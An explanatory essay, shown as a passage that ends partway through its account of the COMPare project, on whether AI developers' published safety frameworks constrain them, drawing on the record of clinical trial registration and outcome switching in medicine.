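# Whether AI safety protocols published in advance constrain what developers later do

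## What registering a plan in advance means in medicine and in AI

Pre-registration means publicly recording a dated plan before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers have done this on a large scale since 2005 by entering their clinical trials in public databases called trial registries, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have done something similar by publishing safety frameworks. In its framework, a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, the level at which a capability counts as dangerous, and what it will do if a model reaches that level.

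People in both fields hope that publishing a rule before the results are known makes it harder to depart from later. An AI developer that follows its rule may have to delay a product or halt development while competitors continue, and people disagree about how much a published document can constrain a developer under that pressure. Medicine has the longer record, and the case for registering trials is easier to state precisely.

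### Choosing the measure after seeing the data

A trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, hospital admissions, blood pressure, and pain at six and twelve weeks. By convention, researchers call a difference between treated and untreated patients statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. So when a treatment does nothing, each outcome still has a 5% chance of a false positive.

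Now suppose a trial measures 20 outcomes, each independent of the others, and the treatment affects none of them. Each outcome has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 0.36, which leaves

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

or a 64% chance of at least one false positive. With five outcomes the figure is 23%, with ten it is 40%. Twenty is not a large number either. Five measures, taken at four points in time and analysed for all patients, for men and for women, make 60 tests, and 60 independent tests would yield at least one false positive 95% of the time. A researcher who picks the measure of success after looking at the data can therefore nearly always find a success.

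In real trials, the chance of a false positive is usually lower than this calculation suggests because outcomes overlap. A drug that seems by luck to lower blood pressure, for example, will probably seem to prevent strokes too. Half the false positives would also make the treatment look harmful. Counting only those that make it look beneficial, 20 independent outcomes give about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. That is still eight times the 5% that most readers of a medical paper assume, and more than ten times the 2.5% that a single outcome would give on the same count.

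Researchers can remove the problem by naming one primary outcome in advance, the measurement they will use to judge the treatment. They may still report the other 19 outcomes, but readers will know which result was the test.

The same calculation applies to whole trials. If companies run 20 trials of a useless drug, on average one will look positive, and if only that one appears in a journal, doctors will think the drug works. Readers can correct for the 19 missing trials only if every trial was listed when it began.

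An AI developer is in a different position because it usually hopes to find that its model lacks a dangerous capability, but it has comparable freedom. It can choose which tests to run, how hard to work at drawing out the model's capabilities, and what score would count as alarming. If it makes those choices after seeing the scores, it can set the threshold just above them. The reason for fixing the choices beforehand therefore applies to AI as well, although the 64% figure does not.

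### From a journal rule to a federal law

The FDA Modernization Act became law in 1997 and ClinicalTrials.gov launched in 2000, according to a timeline from COGR, an association of US research universities. At first, federal rules required registration only for trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and even some of those were missing from the registry, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication*.

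Medical journals acted before Congress did. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its members' journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began recruiting on or after July 1, 2005, except early trials that mainly test for toxicity. Registrations rose sharply that year.

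The editors soon found that registry entries could be uninformative. In *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) complained that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, although US law already required the name. They adopted a list of 20 fields drawn up under the World Health Organization and said they would treat an entry with blank or uninformative fields as inadequate.

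Congress followed on September 27, 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), Public Law 110-85. It requires researchers to register most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase and to post results, normally within a year of completion. The government can fine violators and withhold federal grants. FDAAA allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, which is later than the journal editors' 2005 rule allows, so a trial can comply with the law and still be ineligible for publication in those editors' journals.

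### What a registry entry holds

The registry assigns the registration date, so researchers cannot backdate a plan. The other fields in the editors' list cover the sponsor and funders, the condition, the treatment and what it will be compared with, who may take part, the target number of patients, and the primary and secondary outcomes. For each outcome, the entry should give the time of measurement, as in the editors' example "blood pressure at 12 months".

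Federal regulations have since required more detail in that field. For trials begun since January 2017, eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) requires the name of each primary outcome, the metric, and the time point. An entry of only "depression" would let a researcher choose later among several questionnaires and dates, and requiring all three parts removes most of that choice.

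Sponsors often have good reasons to change their plans, and FDAAA allows them to, but it doesn't let them erase the earlier plan. Sponsors must date each change, and the registry must keep the original entry and every later version of it, apart from routine details such as contacts and recruitment status. Each record has a "History of Changes" link, according to the registry's guide, *How to Read a Study Record*, and readers have been able to compare two versions side by side since June 2024, according to the site's *News and Updates* page. Anyone can check whether a sponsor replaced the primary outcome before or after the last patient's data came in.

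The entry still has gaps. The required registration fields do not include a statistical analysis plan, so a researcher can keep the registered outcome and still try several ways of analysing it. If regulators have not yet cleared a device, the registry normally withholds the entry from the public until they do, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier posting. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the site, also warns that the fields have changed considerably over 25 years, and that a blank on an old record may mean only that the field did not exist at the time (NLM, 2024).

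### The parts of a safety framework

Most safety frameworks have the same main parts, although no regulator or journal drew up a standard form for them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks template from a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, shows these parts most clearly. OpenAI (2023) published an early real example, the Preparedness Framework, in December of that year and has since replaced it.

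A framework starts from a list of capabilities. METR's template lists advanced cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's 2023 list was cyberattacks, weapons (including nuclear and radiological ones), persuasion, and autonomous action by the model.

Each capability has a threshold, a level that triggers a stated action. OpenAI used four grades of risk: low, medium, high and critical. For instance, a model reached "high" for weapons if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that would let someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known threat. The definition did not specify how much improvement was meaningful, so it was much less exact than a trial outcome such as blood pressure at 12 months. OpenAI called its levels speculative. METR's template leaves the thresholds blank for each developer to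 fill in.

The developer uses the test to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. One test METR suggests is to give people without specialist knowledge harmless tasks that require the same skills as weapons work, and compare how they do with and without the model's help. OpenAI committed to testing versions of its models specially trained for misuse, to see the worst case. It also committed to repeating the tests after every more than twofold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. It left the details of the tests to a separate scorecard, which it planned to update often.

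Safeguards lower the risk, such as filters that block dangerous requests or security strong enough to stop criminals from stealing the model. A decision rule connects safeguards to the threshold. Under OpenAI's rule, the company could release a model only if the model's risk, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. The template is stricter about delay, requiring a developer that cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its tests to halt further development until it can.

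The last element is the amendment clause, which sets out how the developer may change the others. OpenAI described its framework as "a living document". METR proposes that a named committee approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and that the developer publish the new text on the day of adoption, with a changelog and links to old versions. It also proposes a yearly audit by an outside organisation.

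| | Trial registry entry | AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Assigned by the registry | Stated by the developer |
| Subject | A treatment and a condition | A dangerous capability |
| Measure | Primary outcome, by name and metric | A test, sometimes left to a later document |
| When to measure | A fixed point, such as 12 months | A trigger, such as a doubling of effective compute |
| Level that matters | No field for it | The threshold |
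| What must follow | Posting the results | Adding safeguards, withholding release or halting development |
| Changes | Registry keeps the old versions | Developer decides what to keep |
| Format | The same fields for every trial | Each developer's own |

The biggest difference is in the row on what must follow. A researcher who registers a study must publicly report the outcome named in advance, even if it is disappointing. A developer with a safety framework has said it will act on what it finds, which may be a much greater sacrifice than publishing an embarrassing result. This is a bigger commitment, yet most of the mechanisms that would let outsiders check whether developers keep it are missing.

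### What a registry for AI would record

A government library runs ClinicalTrials.gov, and by law the public must be able to search it by condition, treatment or sponsor and compare entries easily. AI safety frameworks have no equivalent registry. Developers publish them on their own websites, under their own headings, and keep or remove old versions as they see fit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the layout. Volunteers and researchers fill some of the gap. For example, AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has a copy of OpenAI's 2023 framework, but labels it unofficial and warns that it may lack footnotes and tables.

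Several governments register AI systems, but for other purposes. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) surveyed existing efforts. New York City listed the algorithms its own agencies used, China collected basic facts and a self-assessment from providers whose systems might sway public opinion, and the EU was setting up what amounted to a contact directory for high-risk systems. None of these registries recorded what a developer had promised to do about a dangerous result.

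The national registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would mostly not require developers to commit in advance to how they will respond to test results. Before releasing a large model to the public, a developer would have to report the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security measures, and the results of any safety tests the developer had chosen to run. The developer would confirm or update the entry twice a year, and most of the contents would be confidential. The proposal includes no capability thresholds fixed before testing and no rule for halting development. The closest it comes to a decision rule is in its section on monitoring after release, where developers would state which safety metrics they track, what value triggers a response, and what the response is.

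McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration and saw clinical trials as an example to follow in the long run. They decided against it for now, partly because developers cannot yet report a model's capabilities or total computing power at that stage. That is a sensible objection for a registry meant to inform governments about existing models, but the missing information is a reason for pre-registration, since a plan is worth recording precisely because its author does not yet know how the tests will turn out.

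In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a company could disclose before it begins training a model, which is a closer match to trial registration. Belfield starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The list includes the capability level the company expects, whether that will come near any threshold, how the company will watch for surprises during training, and which internal and outside teams will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. After release, anyone with these disclosures could check whether the company had done what it said.

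Companies may object that expected dates and capabilities are commercial secrets. Belfield accepts that some details should go only to governments or other trusted bodies, and argues that the paperwork would be light because a company planning a large training run already has the information. But if only a government has seen a plan, nobody else can check whether the company followed it. The proposal also calls for disclosure without a registry to standardize what companies report or preserve the first version of each plan.

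The "investigational drug" entries in 2005 showed that better forms would not be enough on their own. A developer could easily fill in a "threshold" field with a phrase too vague for any test result to clearly meet.

### Three meanings of "constrain"

Whether a published protocol constrains its author depends on what "constrain" means, and people who argue about safety frameworks often define it differently.

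- It can mean that the protocol changes conduct: the developer tests, delays or adds a safeguard when it otherwise would not have.
- It can mean that the protocol makes departures visible: outsiders can set the plan beside what happened and see where they differ.
- It can mean that the protocol makes departures punishable: someone other than the author can impose a cost, as journals do by refusing a paper and regulators by levying a fine.

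Changed conduct is the hardest of these to establish because it requires comparing what a developer did with what it would have done without the framework. A developer that cites its framework when delaying a release may have wanted to delay it anyway, perhaps because the product was not ready. A developer that breaks its own rule in one case may still have been more careful in others because the rule existed.

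The visibility of departures from a plan is easier to check. A departure is visible only if the plan has a reliable date, a preserved original and wording definite enough to compare with events. Visibility does not guarantee better conduct. Researchers still commonly report different outcomes from the ones they registered without saying so, a practice called outcome switching, even in trials whose original plans anyone can look up. Someone can punish a departure only if they can see it and have the power and will to act.

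Amendments complicate all three. A developer that rewrites a threshold the week before its model would have crossed it has not broken the new version's rules. If the old version is still available with its date, readers can compare the two and judge the change. No one can punish the change, however, unless the rules for amending the document also bind the developer.

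## Four views on whether a published protocol binds its author

People who have studied safety frameworks disagree about whether publishing one constrains the developer, and most take one of four positions. Some think publication alone does much to constrain the developer. Others expect companies to drop or weaken any rule they write for themselves once following it means falling behind competitors. Many think the rules will hold only if a law requires companies to follow them and someone independent checks that they do. And some think fixed thresholds are the wrong approach, and want companies to publish goals and regular reports on risk instead. Some people hold parts of several positions.

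Much of the argument concerns Anthropic, which published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

### Publication as a source of pressure

Anthropic's original policy tied each threshold to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). For example, ASL-3 included stronger measures to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained how it had expected the original policy to work, and which of its hopes had come true, when it replaced the policy with a third version in February 2026.

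Anthropic hoped first that its protocol would be an "internal forcing function" that made its own staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. The company judged that this had worked. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it put the whole standard into effect in May 2025.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a fuller account of how a published policy can constrain the company that wrote it. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its policy. One aim was to make the models resist jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get answers a model should refuse. This took more than good classifiers. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, other staff had to deal with complaints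 about harmless requests being blocked, someone had to rule on requests for exemptions, and partners who offered the models on other platforms had to run the same filters. These people reported to different managers and had other priorities. If only some of them had cared about jailbreaks, the defence would have failed at its weakest point. Because Anthropic had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported it, anyone who endangered it met resistance. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

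This mechanism requires only that a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it has publicly associated with safety, so it can work even if the company could break its promise. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate, and Karnofsky says that colleagues who propose loosening a safeguard are often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

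OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has similar stated purposes: deciding which capabilities to track, measuring them, safeguarding against severe harm, and building trust. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework as of August 2026. The 2025 version emphasizes planning. Until then, OpenAI thought its models were too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, so measuring them was enough. Stronger models would need safeguards that worked, which called for "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". If a threshold is written down early, staff know what they will have to build before a model arrives that needs it. The framework also describes how OpenAI will show outsiders that its safeguards are sufficient. Even after laws began to require frameworks, OpenAI (2026)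 called this one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and pointed out that it includes practices the law does not require.

Outsiders also put pressure on developers. An early defence of the idea, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, argued that a published policy helps people judge whether a developer's plans are adequate and gives them something definite to criticize. A company risks more by breaking a specific promise than a vague one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards put its reputation at greater risk, because releasing a model anyway would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators.

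Anthropic also hoped its rivals would feel they had to match it, in what it called a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies later introduced comparable classifiers for biological weapons. The footnotes to OpenAI's 2025 framework contain direct evidence of borrowing. In them, OpenAI notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a Meta framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. California, New York and the EU then began to require developers to publish frameworks. On this account, a voluntary document can influence companies that never agreed to it, first by example and later through legislation.

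### Self-written rules under competition

In July 2024, when Anthropic's policy was less than a year old, the policy writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher summarizes their reasoning in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, training a leading model costs a great deal, and the investors and cloud companies that pay for it expect a return and will not tolerate a safety rule that keeps a finished product off the market. In their view, even a laboratory founded by people who care deeply about safety needs more funding and computing power to stay among the leaders, so it has to behave much like a company that cares only about profit.

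The argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. The staff may believe in the policy, and the leaders may have meant it when they signed it. They may still decide that breaking the rule is the responsible choice, because a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research or influence its rivals. Formal powers offer little protection in that situation. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, which supplied most of the company's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and he returned within days.

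Companies also face little pressure to keep a voluntary policy, and no outsider can compel them to. Customers and politicians could in principle punish a company that breaks its word, but as of mid-2024 Meta had published no such policy, and its AI business had not visibly suffered.

Gallagher wrote in 2026 for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies. By then, Gallagher could compare the prediction with actual cases. Gallagher accuses OpenAI and Google of evading their rules by interpreting them conveniently, xAI of ignoring a limit it had set, and Anthropic of changing its policy. In each case, the company that stood to gain from releasing a model had also written the standard and judged whether the model met it. Gallagher concludes that if companies keep writing their own rules, they will all end up with the weakest ones.

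Some frameworks let a developer relax its rules in response to what a rival does. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, if another developer was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, although it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Each exception is defensible on its own, because holding back may achieve little if someone else has already released an equally dangerous model. But if every developer may relax its rules to match its rivals, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

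Another objection is that a company can amend its own promises. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has not committed itself to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". If its leaders will pause when they think a pause is wise and rewrite the policy otherwise, the threshold in the document adds nothing to their judgement at the time. Habryka also recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the policy in public, replied that he had claimed only that its conditions for pausing were clear, not that the company couldn't change them.

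Some of the best support for this position comes from people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky doesn't expect any leading developer to pause or slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy. He expects companies that made commitments mainly to look good to abandon them as soon as keeping them would clearly hurt the company.

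### Law and independent checking

If companies break their promises because of competition, a rule that also applies to their competitors should be easier to keep. A developer that delays a release under such a rule knows that its rivals would have to do the same. Law could therefore make voluntary protocols effective without companies having to care less about profit.

It leaves open who should write the protocols. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, and commissioned a group of experts to advise on a replacement (Transformer, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*). The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy outlined a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify*, a later Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind this approach and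 treats California's SB 53 as its first test.

Singer and colleagues argue that governments face an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule written today may entrench a bad practice, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed to serious harm. They propose that developers, who have most of the technical expertise, design their own protocols and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies would then check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their safeguards work. Legislators could also draw on the accumulated disclosures if they decide to write stricter rules later. Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step, and think California still has to strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate models and assess companies' claims.

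Binding a developer to its protocol takes both a legal duty and inspection, because without inspection only the breaches that happen to come to light are caught. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI criticised California's law for having "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

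Gallagher would go further and have someone other than the companies write the standards. An auditor who checks a developer against a vague framework will probably find that the developer complied. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that companies' accounts must follow. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to define the outcomes they want and for licensed private bodies to compete to develop the technical methods for achieving them. Supporters of trust but verify are more willing to let developers write the first draft, because they doubt that anyone else yet knows enough.

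Many early supporters of voluntary policies expected law to follow. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that voluntary commitments made effective regulation more likely but were no substitute for it, because some companies would not adopt them and oversight would be inadequate. Hubinger says his case for the policies always depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation. He now thinks that is extremely unlikely and that people should therefore expect less of the policies.

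The developers have asked for at least some of this themselves. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited as a merit that companies would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common rules on transparency and accountability, and for public institutions strong enough to test models before release and support independent assessments.

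### Public goals in place of fixed thresholds

Karnofsky led the drafting of the third version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause when it lacked the required safeguards. Writing in his own name, he defends the change partly on the grounds that such a promise is hard to keep. He also argues that a threshold with burdensome consequences does harm long before a model reaches it, because it distorts the judgement of the people who have to decide whether a model has.

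The old policy's upper thresholds covered advanced help with weapons and the automation of AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood that a model at those levels would need protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

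Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have meant declaring that Anthropic must stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to find that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he thought the incentive was bad and would grow as the models improved.

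The usual argument for fixing a threshold in advance is that a developer can't then move it after seeing the scores, but Karnofsky argues that someone still has to interpret those scores. The company is penalized when it declares the threshold crossed, whatever the model can actually do. A heavier penalty is supposed to make the rule more effective, but by this reasoning it also gives the company's staff a stronger reason to read a doubtful result as a pass, which makes the measurement less trustworthy.

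Inconclusive results were common. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky found that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies with human participants could provide better evidence, but they took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Karnofsky calls the gap between "we can't show this is safe" and "we can show this is dangerous" a grey zone, and expects developers to spend a long time in it.

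That also weakens the case for pausing unilaterally. If Anthropic paused while the evidence was unclear, Karnofsky thinks most people would conclude that it was raising a false alarm, and some competitors would welcome the opportunity. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but has very little confidence that anyone could define them in advance.

More generally, Karnofsky thinks rigid commitments make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it predicted badly. Employees may follow the letter of a rule they think pointless while neglecting its purpose. A demanding rule can also draw effort away from better uses. Anthropic worked hard to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes a large model difficult to steal. Karnofsky worries that this led the company to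 neglect many small, unglamorous improvements to its general security.

Karnofsky favours two kinds of document over thresholds that trigger a pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that should be ambitious but achievable, which Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on. Karnofsky compares them to a runner's targets, since someone running five kilometres will go faster by trying to beat a personal best than the world record. If the staff miss a goal, the company is embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed, and performance reviews reflect it. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe how dangerous the company's models are and why it decided to proceed. Karnofsky expects the people writing them to find honesty easier because they no longer have to show that a model falls below some threshold. He also hopes that readers will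 compare different companies' reports and roadmaps, and that a good one will put pressure on the other companies.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later changed their minds. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not carry out. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another critic, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, also preferred an open admission to a quiet breach later, but argued that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them would make future cooperation harder. He sees what remains as statements of intent, and thinks the public can only decide how far to trust Anthropic's leaders. Karnofsky grants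 that the new policy doesn't force the reports to be good, and that he can't be sure the roadmap will work.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who opposed SB 1047 and now works at OpenAI, has a related doubt about legislators. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing what a framework must contain, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and technologists should take the lead. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also praises the law for leaving companies room to experiment while giving the state the information it needs. Ball's argument is compatible with strict thresholds if a company chooses them for itself, whereas Karnofsky's counts against them whoever chooses them, at least while the tests remain so inconclusive. Both assume that nobody can yet write good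 criteria very far in advance.

### The factual questions that divide them

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much a broken promise matters if breaking it was sensible. Much of the rest depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

- Do people keep to the plans they register? If most researchers report the outcomes they named in advance even when nobody is likely to punish them for switching, publication has some force of its own. If they often switch, the sceptics' prediction about AI developers looks more plausible, since researchers usually have less at stake.
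- Does a legal duty work without sanctions? Some organisations may comply simply because the law tells them to. If many ignore a duty that the authorities seldom enforce, requiring developers to follow their own frameworks will achieve little by itself.
- Which checks work? Trust but verify needs some combination of inspection, publicity and penalties that changes what organisations do, and medicine has tried several.
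- Can anyone write a threshold clearly enough for a test to settle whether a model has crossed it? Commercial pressure has little room to influence a result that only one reading fits. Karnofsky's objection is much weaker if clear thresholds are possible, and much stronger if the grey zone is permanent.
- Do AI developers resemble the sponsors of clinical trials? A drug company must answer to a regulator before it can sell a new drug, and it can report a failed trial and carry on with its other products, whereas an AI developer may have to hold back its main one.

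## How closely researchers keep to the plans they register

Most researchers who register a clinical trial report the primary outcome they named. Roughly a third report something different, and few of those tell their readers. Several teams have found this by comparing registered plans with published papers, covering more than 6,000 studies in total. The proportion of researchers who depart from their plans has not clearly fallen since the leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005.

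### Comparing plans with papers

In an early large comparison, *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) checked published results against plans that the public could not see. They searched the paper files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark for randomized trials approved in 1994 and 1995. They found 274 protocols and traced published results for 102 of them. In 82 of those trials, the trial researchers had named a primary outcome in the protocol, the published article or both. In 51 of the 82 (62%), they had changed, dropped or introduced at least one primary outcome. In 11 trials, the article had a primary outcome that did not appear in the protocol. None of the trial researchers told readers that the plan had changed.

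Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although the protocols and papers showed that all 42 had. Some may have forgotten, since the trials were several years old by then.

Anyone can make the same comparison when the registry is public. Mathieu and colleagues did so in 2009 for 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, all from leading journals. Only 147 had been registered before the trial ended with a clearly stated primary outcome, and 89 were not registered at all. Among the 147, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 46 (31%). *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a recent literature review, cites this figure and a lower one, 18%, from a 2017 analysis of 216 cancer trials.

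The largest synthesis is *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which pools 70 articles covering 6,314 studies. The reviewers estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and between 50% and 75% had at least one in a secondary outcome. Some discrepancies were large. In a trial of a tremor treatment, the registered primary outcome was the severity of complications, but the published one was the improvement in hand tremor after three months. In a study of eyesight, the researchers registered visual acuity at six months but published the share of people who developed myopia within three years.

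Rates varied widely across the articles in this synthesis. The reviewers calculated that another similar article could easily report a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%, and they could not explain the spread by field, year or the version of the registry entry checked. They had also wanted to count only undisclosed departures from plans registered in advance, but could not, because 57 of the 89 articles did not report whether researchers had disclosed their changes, and many were unclear about when registration took place. Their estimate therefore includes some changes that researchers disclosed and some departures from plans that were registered late.

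The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that public registration halved the problem, although the Danish figure was 62% and the later figure is about a third. The Danish trials came from one place and period, and 62% is within the range the reviewers would expect from a single new article. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a 2015 review, includes eight studies restricted to trials published after 2007. Their median discrepancy rate was 38%, compared with 31% for all 27 studies in the review.

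Researchers seem to do no better when they register by choice. FDAAA's duty to register covers trials, so researchers usually register cohort studies voluntarily. In these studies, they compare patients who received a treatment with patients who did not, without deciding who gets it. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, a recent *BMJ* paper, covers 124 cohort studies that researchers registered between 2014 and 2016, within a month of starting, and published by 2024. The researchers had switched a primary outcome in 60 of them (48%) and explained why in only two. *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions*, an earlier conference abstract by Song, Jespersen and colleagues on the same research, describes how the new primary outcomes differed from the registered ones. In 21 of 29 cases the researchers had measured something else, and in 15 they had used a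 different time point.

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question and combine their results, also sometimes depart from their plans. They can register a plan in a database called PROSPERO. *A third of systematic reviews changed or did not specify the primary outcome* (2016) reports a discrepancy in the primary outcome in 32% of 96 registered reviews.

### Whether switches favour positive results

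Switching a study's registered primary outcome does the most damage when researchers replace a disappointing outcome with one that happened to succeed. If researchers switched for reasons unrelated to the results, some switches would make the findings look better and others would make them look worse.

| Comparison | Plans examined | Primary outcome differed | Direction of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
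| Chan and colleagues | 82 trials, unpublished protocols | 62% | 16 trials towards significance, 14 away, 21 mixed or unclear |
| Mathieu and colleagues | 147 trials, public registries | 31% | 19 of 23 towards significance |
| *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* | 6,314 studies, mostly in registries | 29–37% | 49–66% of outcome changes towards significance |
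| *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* | 124 cohort studies, public registry | 48% | 44 of 57 studies towards significance |

The two lopsided results come from small numbers. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the direction of only half of the 46 discrepancies they found. When researchers leave an outcome out of a paper, outsiders usually can't tell whether the result was good or bad. The pooled estimate, from 24 articles, is compatible with anything from a clear lean towards significant results to almost none.

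In a smaller pool of seven articles, studies with significant results were slightly less likely than others to contain a discrepancy. This does not rule out bias, because researchers whose registered outcome gave a significant result have little reason to change it. Those who switched outcomes may have looked for a better result and failed to find one, or may have had reasons unrelated to the results.

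Chan and colleagues suggest several innocent or partly innocent explanations for the changes that favoured non-significant results. Researchers testing for side effects may be hoping for a non-significant result. A result just short of significance may seem interesting enough to promote to a primary outcome. Some protocols never named a primary outcome, so the researchers who later chose one may not have realised they were breaking a rule.

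The bias is clearer in how fully researchers report each result. In the Danish trials, the odds that they would report an outcome in full were 2.4 times as high if it was statistically significant. That is equivalent to reporting 71% of significant outcomes in full and 50% of the others. For harms, the odds were 4.7 times as high. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* also found that the odds of an outcome being non-significant were about twice as high if it was incompletely reported. When Chan and colleagues asked researchers why they had left out measures of benefit, the teams behind 7 of 23 trials cited a lack of statistical significance. Equal numbers cited a lack of space and a lack of clinical importance.

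Across 22 articles in the 2023 synthesis, industry-funded studies were between 9% and 39% less likely than others to contain an outcome discrepancy, even though their funders often had a product to sell. Drug companies may be more careful because regulators examine their protocols, but the reviewers did not test that explanation.

### The COMPare project

Most of these comparisons appeared years after the papers they examined. A team at Oxford University tried to correct the record soon after each trial was published. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe checking all 67 trials published between October 19 and November 30, 2015, in five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

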